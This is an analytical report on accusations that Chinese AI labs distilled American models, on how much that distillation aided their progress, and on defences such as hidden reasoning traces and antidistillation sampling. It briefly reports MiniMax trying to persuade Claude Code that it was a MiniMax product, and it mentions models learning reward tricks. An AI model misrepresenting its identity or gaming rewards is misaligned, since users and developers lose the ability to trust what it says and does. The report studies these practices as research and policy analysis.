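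OpenAI and Anthropic have each accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot, apparently based on separate records, and that is probably the best corroboration available. The government's advisory adds less than it first appears to, because some of its most striking details were already in Anthropic's February post, such as MiniMax redirecting its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies may well have their own intelligence, but they have not published it. Writing in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Chen and Li (2026) complain in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies provided no evidence, and on this point they are mostly right. The advisory's many specific allegations are useful to a provider looking for the same behaviour, but readers have to take them on trust.

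The accusers also have interests in the outcome. Anthropic, which had long supported export controls on chips, presented its February findings as a reason to keep those controls, and both companies compete with cheap Chinese models. SecureWorld considers the advisory part of a broader push by the Trump administration. These interests are a good reason to want someone else to see the records, though they don't make the records false.

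### From exchanges to training

Even if a provider knew exactly who sent each request, its records would not show what the customer did with the responses. That has to be inferred, mostly from the requests.

Some of the requests are hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. That would be useful to a developer collecting reasoning traces, but not to a customer who only wanted the answer. The censorship requests, which included questions about dissidents and party leaders, also look like training material. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to teach its own models to steer away from such topics.

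The evidence on MiniMax is the most complete, because Anthropic watched the campaign from data collection to the release of MiniMax's model. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. According to SecureWorld's account of the advisory, MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that it was a MiniMax product. A developer might do this to keep the name "Claude" out of its training examples, because a model trained on examples containing it could introduce itself as Claude. A company secretly running Claude behind its own product might do the same.

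Chinese developers could also have sent many of the exchanges for reasons other than distillation. AI companies routinely test rival models, and their programmers use coding assistants, including Claude, to write software. Both activities produce automated traffic about programming. Anthropic also describes tens of thousands of variations on one prompt coming from hundreds of coordinated accounts, which these activities don't produce, but it hasn't said what share of its 16 million exchanges fits that pattern.

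DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are fewer than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train its own distilled models, but 150 times as many as the Stanford group needed for s1. Some of them asked for grades instead of text to copy. The exchanges could therefore have been anything from a side experiment to an important contribution, and the count covers only Claude. Anthropic can't say precisely how much the laboratories gained, according to Fox News.

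The agencies went further and called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training DeepSeek-V3 "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. If Anthropic's count of 150,000 answers is typical, the price of the data can't have been the main omission. At $15 per million output tokens, which Anthropic charged for its Sonnet models in 2025, that many answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $11,000. The criticism makes more sense if "cost" includes what American companies spent on developing the models that were distilled. SecureWorld notes that the agencies used DeepSeek's own technical report against it and offered no independent accounting.

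### Checking the dates

Comparing release dates is one of the few checks an outsider can make, because a model can't have been distilled from one that didn't exist when it was trained.

According to SecureWorld, the agencies said DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of R1 and V3, and that it targeted several GPT-4 variants, Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, previews of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month. Only the GPT-4 variants on that list were available by then. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

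The claim could still be true of later versions, because DeepSeek kept the names when it updated V3 in March 2025, R1 in May, and V3 again from August onwards. Claude 3.7 and the first Gemini 2.5 previews came out in time to be used for the May version of R1. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 could only have been used for the later V3 models. Neither SecureWorld nor CyberScoop specifies which versions the agencies meant, and CyberScoop refers to an "R3", presumably a slip for V3. The list is therefore reasonable evidence about DeepSeek's work in 2025, but it is almost no help in judging whether the original R1 learned its reasoning from American models.

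DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. They accepted that the base model had probably absorbed AI-written text, because it was trained on the web. Since o1 hid its reasoning, DeepSeek would have had difficulty copying that reasoning directly.

The dates are less of a problem for the accusation against Kimi K3. The agencies said that Moonshot extracted data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic published its safety documentation for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is a short time to develop a new model but long enough to collect responses and fine-tune on them. Anthropic gives the accusation some support in its September misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), where it writes that one distillation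 case involved its strongest class of models.

OpenAI's accusation fits K3 less well. The activity OpenAI found began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after the release. Only the first two weeks of traffic could have contributed to K3 as first released, and Moonshot must have been close to finishing the model during that time. The rest would have been useful for an update or a later model.

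### What Chinese developers have published

For an investigation published in November 2026, Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. In them, the people who used the American models describe what they did, so the evidence doesn't depend on a provider's logs.

In the Shanghai Jiao Tong University paper described earlier, for example, researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into training examples for a Qwen model. The investigation, carried by the Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes two more cases. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026 researchers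 at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

The Alibaba paper is probably the most telling of these, because its researchers work for a company that competes with OpenAI, whose terms restrict such use. It isn't clear whether the work fell under one of the exceptions, and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

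Reuters concludes that distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China, with companies developing software to automate it and specialist workers preparing the data. A former Alibaba engineer said it is attractive because a team pays once for an expensive answer from an American model, then uses it repeatedly in training. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, also found Chinese papers that explicitly describe distilling Western models, particularly their reasoning traces.

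The papers Reuters describes are good evidence that the practice is common, and anyone can read them to check. They are poor evidence for the largest accusations, because researchers publish the projects they are willing to be known for, and the examples mostly involve older teacher models, modest amounts of data and small student models. None of the papers reveals what went into a flagship model such as Kimi K3 or mentions fraudulent accounts. They support the providers' logs only in a general way, by showing that Chinese developers want American outputs for training and know how to use them.

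### What Beijing knew

The agencies wrote in the advisory that the companies had "likely" acted with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). According to CyberScoop, political leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. SecureWorld notes that the agencies inferred the government's awareness and presented no direct evidence of state direction.

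Reuters found no Chinese government document that tells companies to distil American models. Government documents do encourage distillation in general, as a way to spread cheap AI through the economy. In January 2026, eight government agencies included support for it in a policy on AI in manufacturing, which a factory could follow by distilling an open Chinese model to inspect its products. The cities of Shanghai and Shenzhen have promoted ways to reduce the computing that AI needs.

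By the summer of 2026 the Chinese government knew of the allegations, because American officials raised them with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have also asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of their outputs for training begins, one person told Reuters. That suggests the companies thought the practice might cause trouble with Beijing, which would be odd if the state had ordered it. But the report comes from a single anonymous source, and the regulator did not comment.

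### Denials and the countercharge

China's embassy in Washington dismissed the White House memo in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July the Ministry of Commerce gave the government's first direct response to the accusations about Kimi K3. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the response as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, notes that the ministry flatly rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. That argument doesn't contradict the denial, but the ministry would have little need for it if everyone believed the denial.

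On 9 September, the day after the advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li report.

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News in February. Moonshot did not return CyberScoop's request for comment in July, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in September. Their silence proves nothing, since a company might not want to discuss its training data whatever it contained. But apart from DeepSeek's statement about R1, none of them has publicly offered another explanation for the traffic.

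In July, the ministry countered that many American companies have used Chinese models for distillation in their own research and training. Bespoke Labs, the Stanford group and the Berkeley laboratory behind Sky-T1 all openly trained models on the outputs of Chinese models. The ministry's claim about "many" companies goes beyond these examples, and Chen and Li give no list of names to support it.

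The main difference is that R1's licence allows anyone to train on its outputs, while Anthropic's terms forbid the same use of Claude. The American projects therefore do not show that Washington excuses conduct it condemns in others, but they do support the ministry's narrower point that distillation is normal practice. The American agencies accept that point.

The charge of a double standard is stronger when it comes to copyright. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for allegedly training on their copyrighted work without permission. The companies are asking for protection against others who train on their outputs while defending their own right to train on other people's work.

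## How much of Chinese open models' progress is due to distillation?

Nobody has measured how much of Chinese open-weight models' progress comes from distillation. Estimates range from "the main reason" to a convenience the companies could do without, and the evidence fits something in between. Distillation probably saves Chinese labs a good deal of computing. But most of the gap with American models had closed by January 2025, before the largest distillation campaigns that providers have counted, and the accused companies also do a lot of their own training.

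### The rival claims

In September 2026, American security agencies called distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to The Straits Times. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and the article includes no figures from either side.

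Some critics of the Chinese companies make weaker claims than the official does. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. Wildeford and his co-author Theo Bearman, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want the US government to sanction the companies, but they call the amount of ability transferred "unclear and disputed". They also worry that distillation makes China look more capable of independent progress than it is. They compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in producing long-range missiles.

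Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that commentators have overstated the effect of distillation. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils from other models. He points out that American laboratories pay billions of dollars to firms that hire doctors, scientists and other experts to write worked solutions. He argues that Chinese laboratories could hire Chinese experts to do the same, and use American models mainly because that is much cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent laboratories most because companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

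The two sides are partly answering different questions. The US official was explaining past progress, while Beren was predicting what would happen if access stopped. A company could have learned a great deal from Claude and still lose little if cut off, provided it can buy examples that are nearly as good elsewhere at a higher price.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To calculate China's lag on a given day, it takes the best Chinese score and finds when the best American model was last at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. On this measure, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023. The lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months, and was 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

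Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Since January 2026, the open models have been an average of four months, or eight ECI points, behind. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

The gap can look different in months than in points. Eight points is also the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months is shorter because scores at the frontier rise in jumps. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which put it between GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025). K2.6 was five months behind, counting from when Gemini 3 Pro passed its level. If it had scored two points lower, just below GPT-5, the lag would have been eight months.

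The longest series measured in points comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American research group. Its values are approximate readings from an Epoch chart.

| Source | What it compares | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCSP | Best Chinese and American models, ECI | September 2023 | about 26 points |
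| SCSP | Same | January 2025 | about 3 points |
| SCSP | Same | November 2025 | about 9 points |
| SCSP | Kimi K3 (158) and Claude Fable 5 (163), ECI | mid-2026 | 5 points |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | July 2026 | about 6 months |

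The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (reported in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The estimate comes from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap was a little longer on simulated attacks that take many steps.

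Some widely reported figures make the gap look much smaller. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* covers a Bloomberg Intelligence report from October 2026 that put the gap at 3%, down from about 9% in May. The 3% is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single set of tests, LiveBench. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a similar figure, 2.7%, from Stanford's annual AI Index. Neither percentage converts easily into time. When leading models score above 90% on a test, a few points can separate models released many months apart.

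By late November 2026, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47 on another composite index, from the company Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. Chinese models therefore came within reach of the frontier or fell further behind that autumn, depending on the measure, so any claim about what narrowed the gap has to specify which measure it uses.

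### What distillation could save

Chinese developers stay this close with much less computing power, which needs explaining. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and examines whether a lab could make up a tenfold disadvantage.

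Epoch AI considers three ways a poorer laboratory could keep up with richer ones. It could invent better methods, but richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. It could copy methods that others invented, as several laboratories did within months of OpenAI releasing its first reasoning model. But richer laboratories can copy methods too, and the copier still has to spend months on its own training run. The third way is distillation, which Epoch AI finds the most convincing explanation because it helps poorer laboratories much more than richer ones.

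Epoch AI's estimate of the saving comes from three cases:

- When DeepSeek distilled R1 into the Qwen models, it raised their scores by as much as several times more pretraining would have done on science questions, and hundreds of times more or beyond on maths.
- Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so this is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
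- OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI guesses from these cases, with little confidence, that distillation can cut the computing needed for broad ability several-fold, but not tenfold. A fourfold saving, for example, would leave a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing still 2.5 times short. The cases only roughly indicate what a Chinese company gains from Claude, because OpenAI has full access to its own teacher models and the R1 result covers a few tests that suit distillation unusually well.

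Distillation's contribution can't be reliably estimated by crediting it with whatever computing doesn't explain, because American companies differ so much in how well they use computing that the remainder could be almost any size. According to Epoch, Alibaba trained the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B with about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scored 145.8 on the ECI. GPT-5 appeared two weeks later and scored 150.0 with perhaps 14 times as much computing as the Qwen model. xAI's Grok 4 scored only 147.4, though it used about 100 times as much as the Qwen model, by a speculative estimate.

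### What happens to the copied answers

Estimates based on how laboratories train models tend to be lower. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026), Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, assesses Anthropic's accusations against each company. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have more than a negligible effect on its V4 model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, so the two companies had enough to improve their models noticeably. He still doubts that distillation was crucial to them, and thinks its effect would be hard to express in months of progress.

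Lambert's verdict on DeepSeek may be too dismissive. By his own assumption about the length of each exchange, 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. That many tokens would matter for a small model, but much less for one with 1.6 trillion parameters.

Lambert's main argument is that laboratories now get most of their improvement from reinforcement learning. Most of the computing for that goes into generating attempts by the model being trained, which another company's model can't do for it. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he describes copied answers as a starting point, followed by more data, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. He says they help most when a model enters a subject where its developer has no good examples, such as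 the research physics problems on which American models are far ahead.

Beren agrees, and adds that laboratories can also manage without the starting point. A developer can have its model attempt each problem many times, then fine-tune it on the correct attempts, which wastes computing but works. He argues that a teacher's answers don't solve the harder problems that come later, which are getting varied tasks and reliable automatic checks, and stopping the model from finding tricks that earn the reward without doing the work.

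The argument is persuasive about where the effort goes, but it doesn't show how much a better starting model helps. Reinforcement learning is more productive on a model that already succeeds more often, so training on a small set of copied answers first could greatly reduce the computing needed later. Both men are also drawing on their knowledge of American companies and research groups, and neither has inside knowledge of Moonshot or Alibaba.

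Lambert also disputes the agencies' claim about Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. He thinks Fable 5 came out too late to affect K3, since five weeks left little time for the long work that normally follows the first fine-tuning. Moonshot could have used older Claude models, which the agencies also listed.

### Did the gap follow the campaigns?

The SCSP series fits poorly with distillation being the main cause, because the gap should then have shrunk as distillation grew. The gap fell by about 23 points between September 2023 and January 2025, but the agencies date the distillation campaigns only from "at least late 2024". It then widened by six points by November 2025, when, according to the agencies, DeepSeek and Moonshot were both distilling several American models.

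There are good replies to this argument. The Chinese companies may have started distilling earlier than anyone can document. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. American companies may also have sped up in 2025, widening the gap even though distillation was helping. And the gap was smallest just after DeepSeek released R1, when the whole industry was learning to build reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that reasoning gave a much larger boost than most new methods, so early adopters would have gained on everyone else for a while.

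SCSP warns that the convergence does not show what caused it. The same caution applies to Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap to five points. Moonshot had allegedly distilled several Claude models by then, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that K3 is also by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4.

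Comparing companies gives a slightly better test. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max 150.2 and Z.AI's GLM-5.1 149.9, differences well within Epoch's margins of error. By then Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. It had published no count for Z.AI, and the first Alibaba campaign it counted began two days after the Qwen model came out. The three models scored about the same even though the companies had very different records of distillation.

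But those records include only what Anthropic detected and chose to publish, and nothing the companies may have taken from OpenAI or Google. Chinese laboratories also distil from each other's open models, according to Beren, so a laboratory that never sent a request to Claude could have distilled from Claude indirectly through Kimi.

### Models that call themselves Claude

Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. Lambert explains this as a side effect of fine-tuning on another model's text. The student model learns which words tend to occur together, so phrases that appear regularly in the teacher's reasoning also appear in the student's. He thinks a student would be more likely to learn to call itself Claude from Claude's raw reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide, than from its ordinary answers. If he is right, a model identifying itself as Claude is decent evidence that its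 developer trained it on text from Claude.

A model's resemblance to another model, or its use of that model's name, is much weaker evidence of how much the developer gained from distillation. A few thousand examples could teach a model to use the name, and a developer who distilled heavily could remove it with a simple text filter. The web also contains a lot of AI-written text, so any recent model would show some resemblance. The resemblance also doesn't identify the direct teacher, since a model trained on Kimi's answers may pick up phrases Kimi learned from Claude.

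Liu and colleagues' sentence-tracing method can estimate how often a student model writes sentences that come from its teacher. To use it on Kimi, an investigator would need Claude's probabilities for each token and a copy of Kimi from before any distillation. Anthropic has the probabilities, and Moonshot may have the earlier copy. Even with both, the method would trace Kimi's wording rather than its ability, and two models can solve a problem equally well in different words.

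### Laboratories without a strong teacher

The best test would compare Chinese developers with a laboratory that had similar talent and computing power but no access to a stronger model. DeepSeek's experiments come closest to this. R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher's traces, so a teacher is not essential. But on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, distillation from R1 beat reinforcement learning alone by a wide margin. The difference might be far smaller at the frontier, where developers have better base models and much more computing power for reinforcement learning.

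Beren notes that Microsoft also deliberately developed reasoning in a recent model without using other models' reasoning traces, but he doubts that it removed them all from its training text, because the internet is now full of them. American companies that are barred by the providers' terms from training on Claude or GPT don't make a good control group either. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently but used text from Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. If Moonshot, which makes Kimi, distilled Claude as it is accused of doing, some of Claude's ability may have reached Inkling that way.

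No outsider has better access to OpenAI's models than OpenAI itself. In August 2025 it released GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model trained with about as much computing as the Qwen model from the month before. GPT-OSS-120B scored 140.8 on the ECI, and the Qwen model scored 145.8. Access to a strong teacher evidently doesn't guarantee a strong student, and Alibaba must have been doing something else well. The comparison is limited, though, because the margins of error overlap and OpenAI had little reason to make a free model as good as the ones it sells.

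A sudden loss of access would be even more informative. Providers strengthened their defences in autumn 2026, but the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at around the same time. If Chinese models now fall behind, or are released late as Z.AI's reportedly have been, either change could be responsible.

### Skills that should be missing

A model that learned mainly by copying should do well on problems like those it copied and worse on unfamiliar ones. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro seems to show this pattern. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as American models that were two months old. CAISI included two tests whose questions the developers had not seen, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

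| Test | Held out? | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | no | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | no | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | no | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | yes | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | yes | 46 | 63 | 79 |

DeepSeek matched or beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the maths and science tests but trailed it by 16 or 17 points on the two held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. But any developer that tunes its model to well-known tests will produce the same pattern, whether or not it distils another model. Lambert says Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks differently because good scores win them attention, and that this makes them look closer to the frontier than they are. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are also hard for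 reasons other than being held out.

A more specific prediction is that distilled models should be weak at skills that providers refuse to sell. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applies this prediction to cyber attacks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so answers collected from Claude would include little of that help. A student model trained on those answers should be good at general programming but poor at breaking into systems.

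Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index when it came out, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models at cyberattacks. On a test using 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 scored 32%, while the best American models averaged 76%. Those models gained full control in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 never did. On a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, so they measured skills that a customer could not have extracted.

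GLM-5.2 is evidence against this explanation. The agencies accuse its developer, Z.AI, of distilling Claude too, yet CAISI found that the model lagged less in cyber skills than overall. If the filters had kept those skills out of its training data, it should have lagged more in them. UK AISI's finding that open models are catching up in cyber skills is also evidence against the explanation. K3's cyber estimate has a wider margin of error than the other models' because it comes from a single benchmark. K3 might also have shown the same weakness if Moonshot had never used Claude, because a company short of computing power would be weakest at skills that need the most reinforcement learning, which probably include developing attacks.

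## Can a provider make its outputs useless for training a rival?

Refusing a request keeps the answer out of a rival's training data, but a provider can't refuse every request, so providers and researchers have looked for ways to answer customers while giving a distiller little to learn from. Providers can hide the model's reasoning, reword it so that a model trained on it learns less, give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distilling, or mark the text so that they can later detect that another model was trained on it. In experiments, some of these methods make distillation much less efficient, but the effect shrinks when the distiller adapts. Nobody has yet shown that any of them stops a capable distiller without also spoiling the product for other customers.

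### Hiding the reasoning

The most common defence is to withhold the reasoning trace. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic return a summary instead, and that many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities. The summary gives a distiller a short account of how the model reached its answer, without the false starts and rechecking that R1's students learned to imitate.

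An agent also writes short notes to itself between tool calls, and a student model can learn from these too. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses a small model, Haiku 4.5, to rewrite notes of 50 to 500 tokens as shorter paraphrases, according to rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic tested the summaries by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from real use. The students gained clearly less on coding and cyber tasks, but the results on biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

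Anthropic's test also stopped after fine-tuning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a serious laboratory would go on to reinforcement learning, and that a defence that looks effective before that stage can fail after it. They distilled a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using either the full traces or material based only on summaries and answers. The student that learned from summaries was worse at first, but after reinforcement learning the two students performed essentially the same on the harder maths tests. The result was similar when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

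The likely reason is that a summary can teach the student to succeed occasionally, which is all reinforcement learning needs to start. But none of the students that went through both stages had more than 3 billion parameters, and all the tests were in maths, whereas Anthropic measured long tasks with tools, so both results could be right. Even if Javaheri and colleagues' finding holds for large models, a distiller working from summaries would still have to make up the difference with reinforcement learning on its own chips, which would matter more to a laboratory short of computing power than to one with plenty.

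Outsiders can also partly recover reasoning that a provider hides, although providers have closed some of the gaps.

Honest customers also lose something, because a researcher who gets only a summary of the model's reasoning can't check each step that led to an answer. But summaries help keep passwords and access keys that appear in the reasoning out of the model's replies, so providers have a reason to use them besides preventing distillation.

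### Reasoning too terse to follow

Some models now write reasoning traces that are hard to learn from, even without any deliberate defence. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren et al., 2026) compared the reasoning of several leading models and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest and densest. When checking the number of outer electrons in a molecule, Astra wrote only "48+18+36=102", while Claude Opus 4.8 first stated how many electrons each carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atom contributes.

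The researchers then gave one model's reasoning to another as part of the prompt. Strong models could use Astra's terse traces almost without loss, but weaker models benefited only partly and sometimes failed to give an answer that the trace already stated. This resembles the capacity gap in the Apple researchers' scaling law, where a weak student can learn less from a better teacher. The researchers didn't train any models on the traces, so the effect on distillation is a guess. If the same pattern holds in training, terse reasoning would mostly hinder small students, and the companies that American providers worry about have large ones.

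### Reasoning that teaches badly

*Antidistillation sampling* is a way to show customers the whole trace while making it a poor teacher. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the method, which works on each token as the model writes it. The provider keeps a small model, called a proxy, as a stand-in for the distiller's student. Software uses the proxy to estimate how much a student would gain from training on each possible next token, then makes the instructive tokens less likely and the unhelpful ones more likely. In simplified form,

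q′(y) ∝ q(y) × exp(−λ v(y))

where q(y) is the teacher's normal probability for token y, v(y) is how much a student would learn from it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the model writes normally.

In the earlier algebra example, the teacher gave "factor" 60%, "expand" 30% and "substitute" 10%. Suppose only "factor" would teach the student anything, so its v is 1 and the others' are 0. With λ = 1, their probabilities become about 36%, 48% and 16%. The teacher may still solve the problem by expanding, but "factor" appears less often in the student's training data.

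The model also picks its own best choice less often, so it makes more mistakes. On a test of school maths problems, Libon and colleagues reported roughly a 40% drop in the student's accuracy for a 20% drop in the teacher's. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), the method's traces often contain ungrammatical text, nonsense words and endless repetition. In one example, a model answering a question about aeroplane seats repeated the question and wrote "raid" over and over.

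A distiller can remove any damage that a customer can see. When Libon and colleagues deleted the repeated passages before training, the student's accuracy rose well above that of a student trained on the unedited traces. This required no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence.

Later papers try harder to keep the traces readable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting each trace after the model has finished it, so that a person can still follow the argument but a student model trained on it learns less. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a defence by how fluent and usable its traces are, as well as by whether the teacher still gets the right answer.

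The most impressive result comes from *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), in which students trained on rewritten traces scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, close to guessing. On school maths, rewriting cut a student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose slightly. But other researchers found that rewriting had shortened the project's published maths traces from a median of 240 words to 2. Traces that short teach a student little, but they also give an honest reader almost no information, so the method came close to withholding the reasoning altogether.

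### A distiller who adapts

Most of these tests assumed a distiller who asks each question once and learns equally from every reply. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, the same researchers who measured the two-word traces, treat the problem as a contest between two players instead. The provider chooses what text to release, but has to stay within a set distance of its undefended model, measured by KL divergence, so that the product remains useful. The distiller can't invent new text, but can decide how much weight to give each released example, again within a limit. The provider wants to make the value of the training data as low as possible, and the distiller wants to make it as high as possible:

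min (over releases) max (over weightings) E[v(x, y)]

Here v(x, y) is how much a student would learn from response y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and responses.

Each player's best reply to the other has a simple form. The provider multiplies the normal probabilities by exp(−λv), which is the rule that antidistillation sampling approximates. The distiller multiplies the released probabilities by exp(ηv), where η measures how selective it is. The two together give

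q(y | x) × exp((η − λ) v(x, y))

up to a constant. If η equals λ, the defence cancels out, and the student trains on the same mixture it would have had without any defence. In the algebra example, counting each "factor" about 2.7 times as heavily restores the original 60%, 30% and 10%. A real distiller can't do this perfectly, because it has to estimate v from a limited number of examples and can't give extra weight to a trace that the provider never released.

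Estimating v token by token also slows the provider's model down. Allouah and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with those of the proxy:

q′(y) ∝ q(y)^(1−γ) × p(y)^γ

where p is the proxy's probability and γ is its share in the blend. This lowers the probability of anything the teacher finds much more likely than a weaker model does. If the proxy gave "factor" 20%, "expand" 30% and "substitute" 50%, a γ of 0.65 would leave each word at about one third. The provider is in effect selling a model that writes a little more like a weak one.

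The tests of both defences used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the student. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and MATH consists of much harder competition problems. "Passive" students gave every trace equal weight, while "adaptive" students gave more weight to the useful ones.

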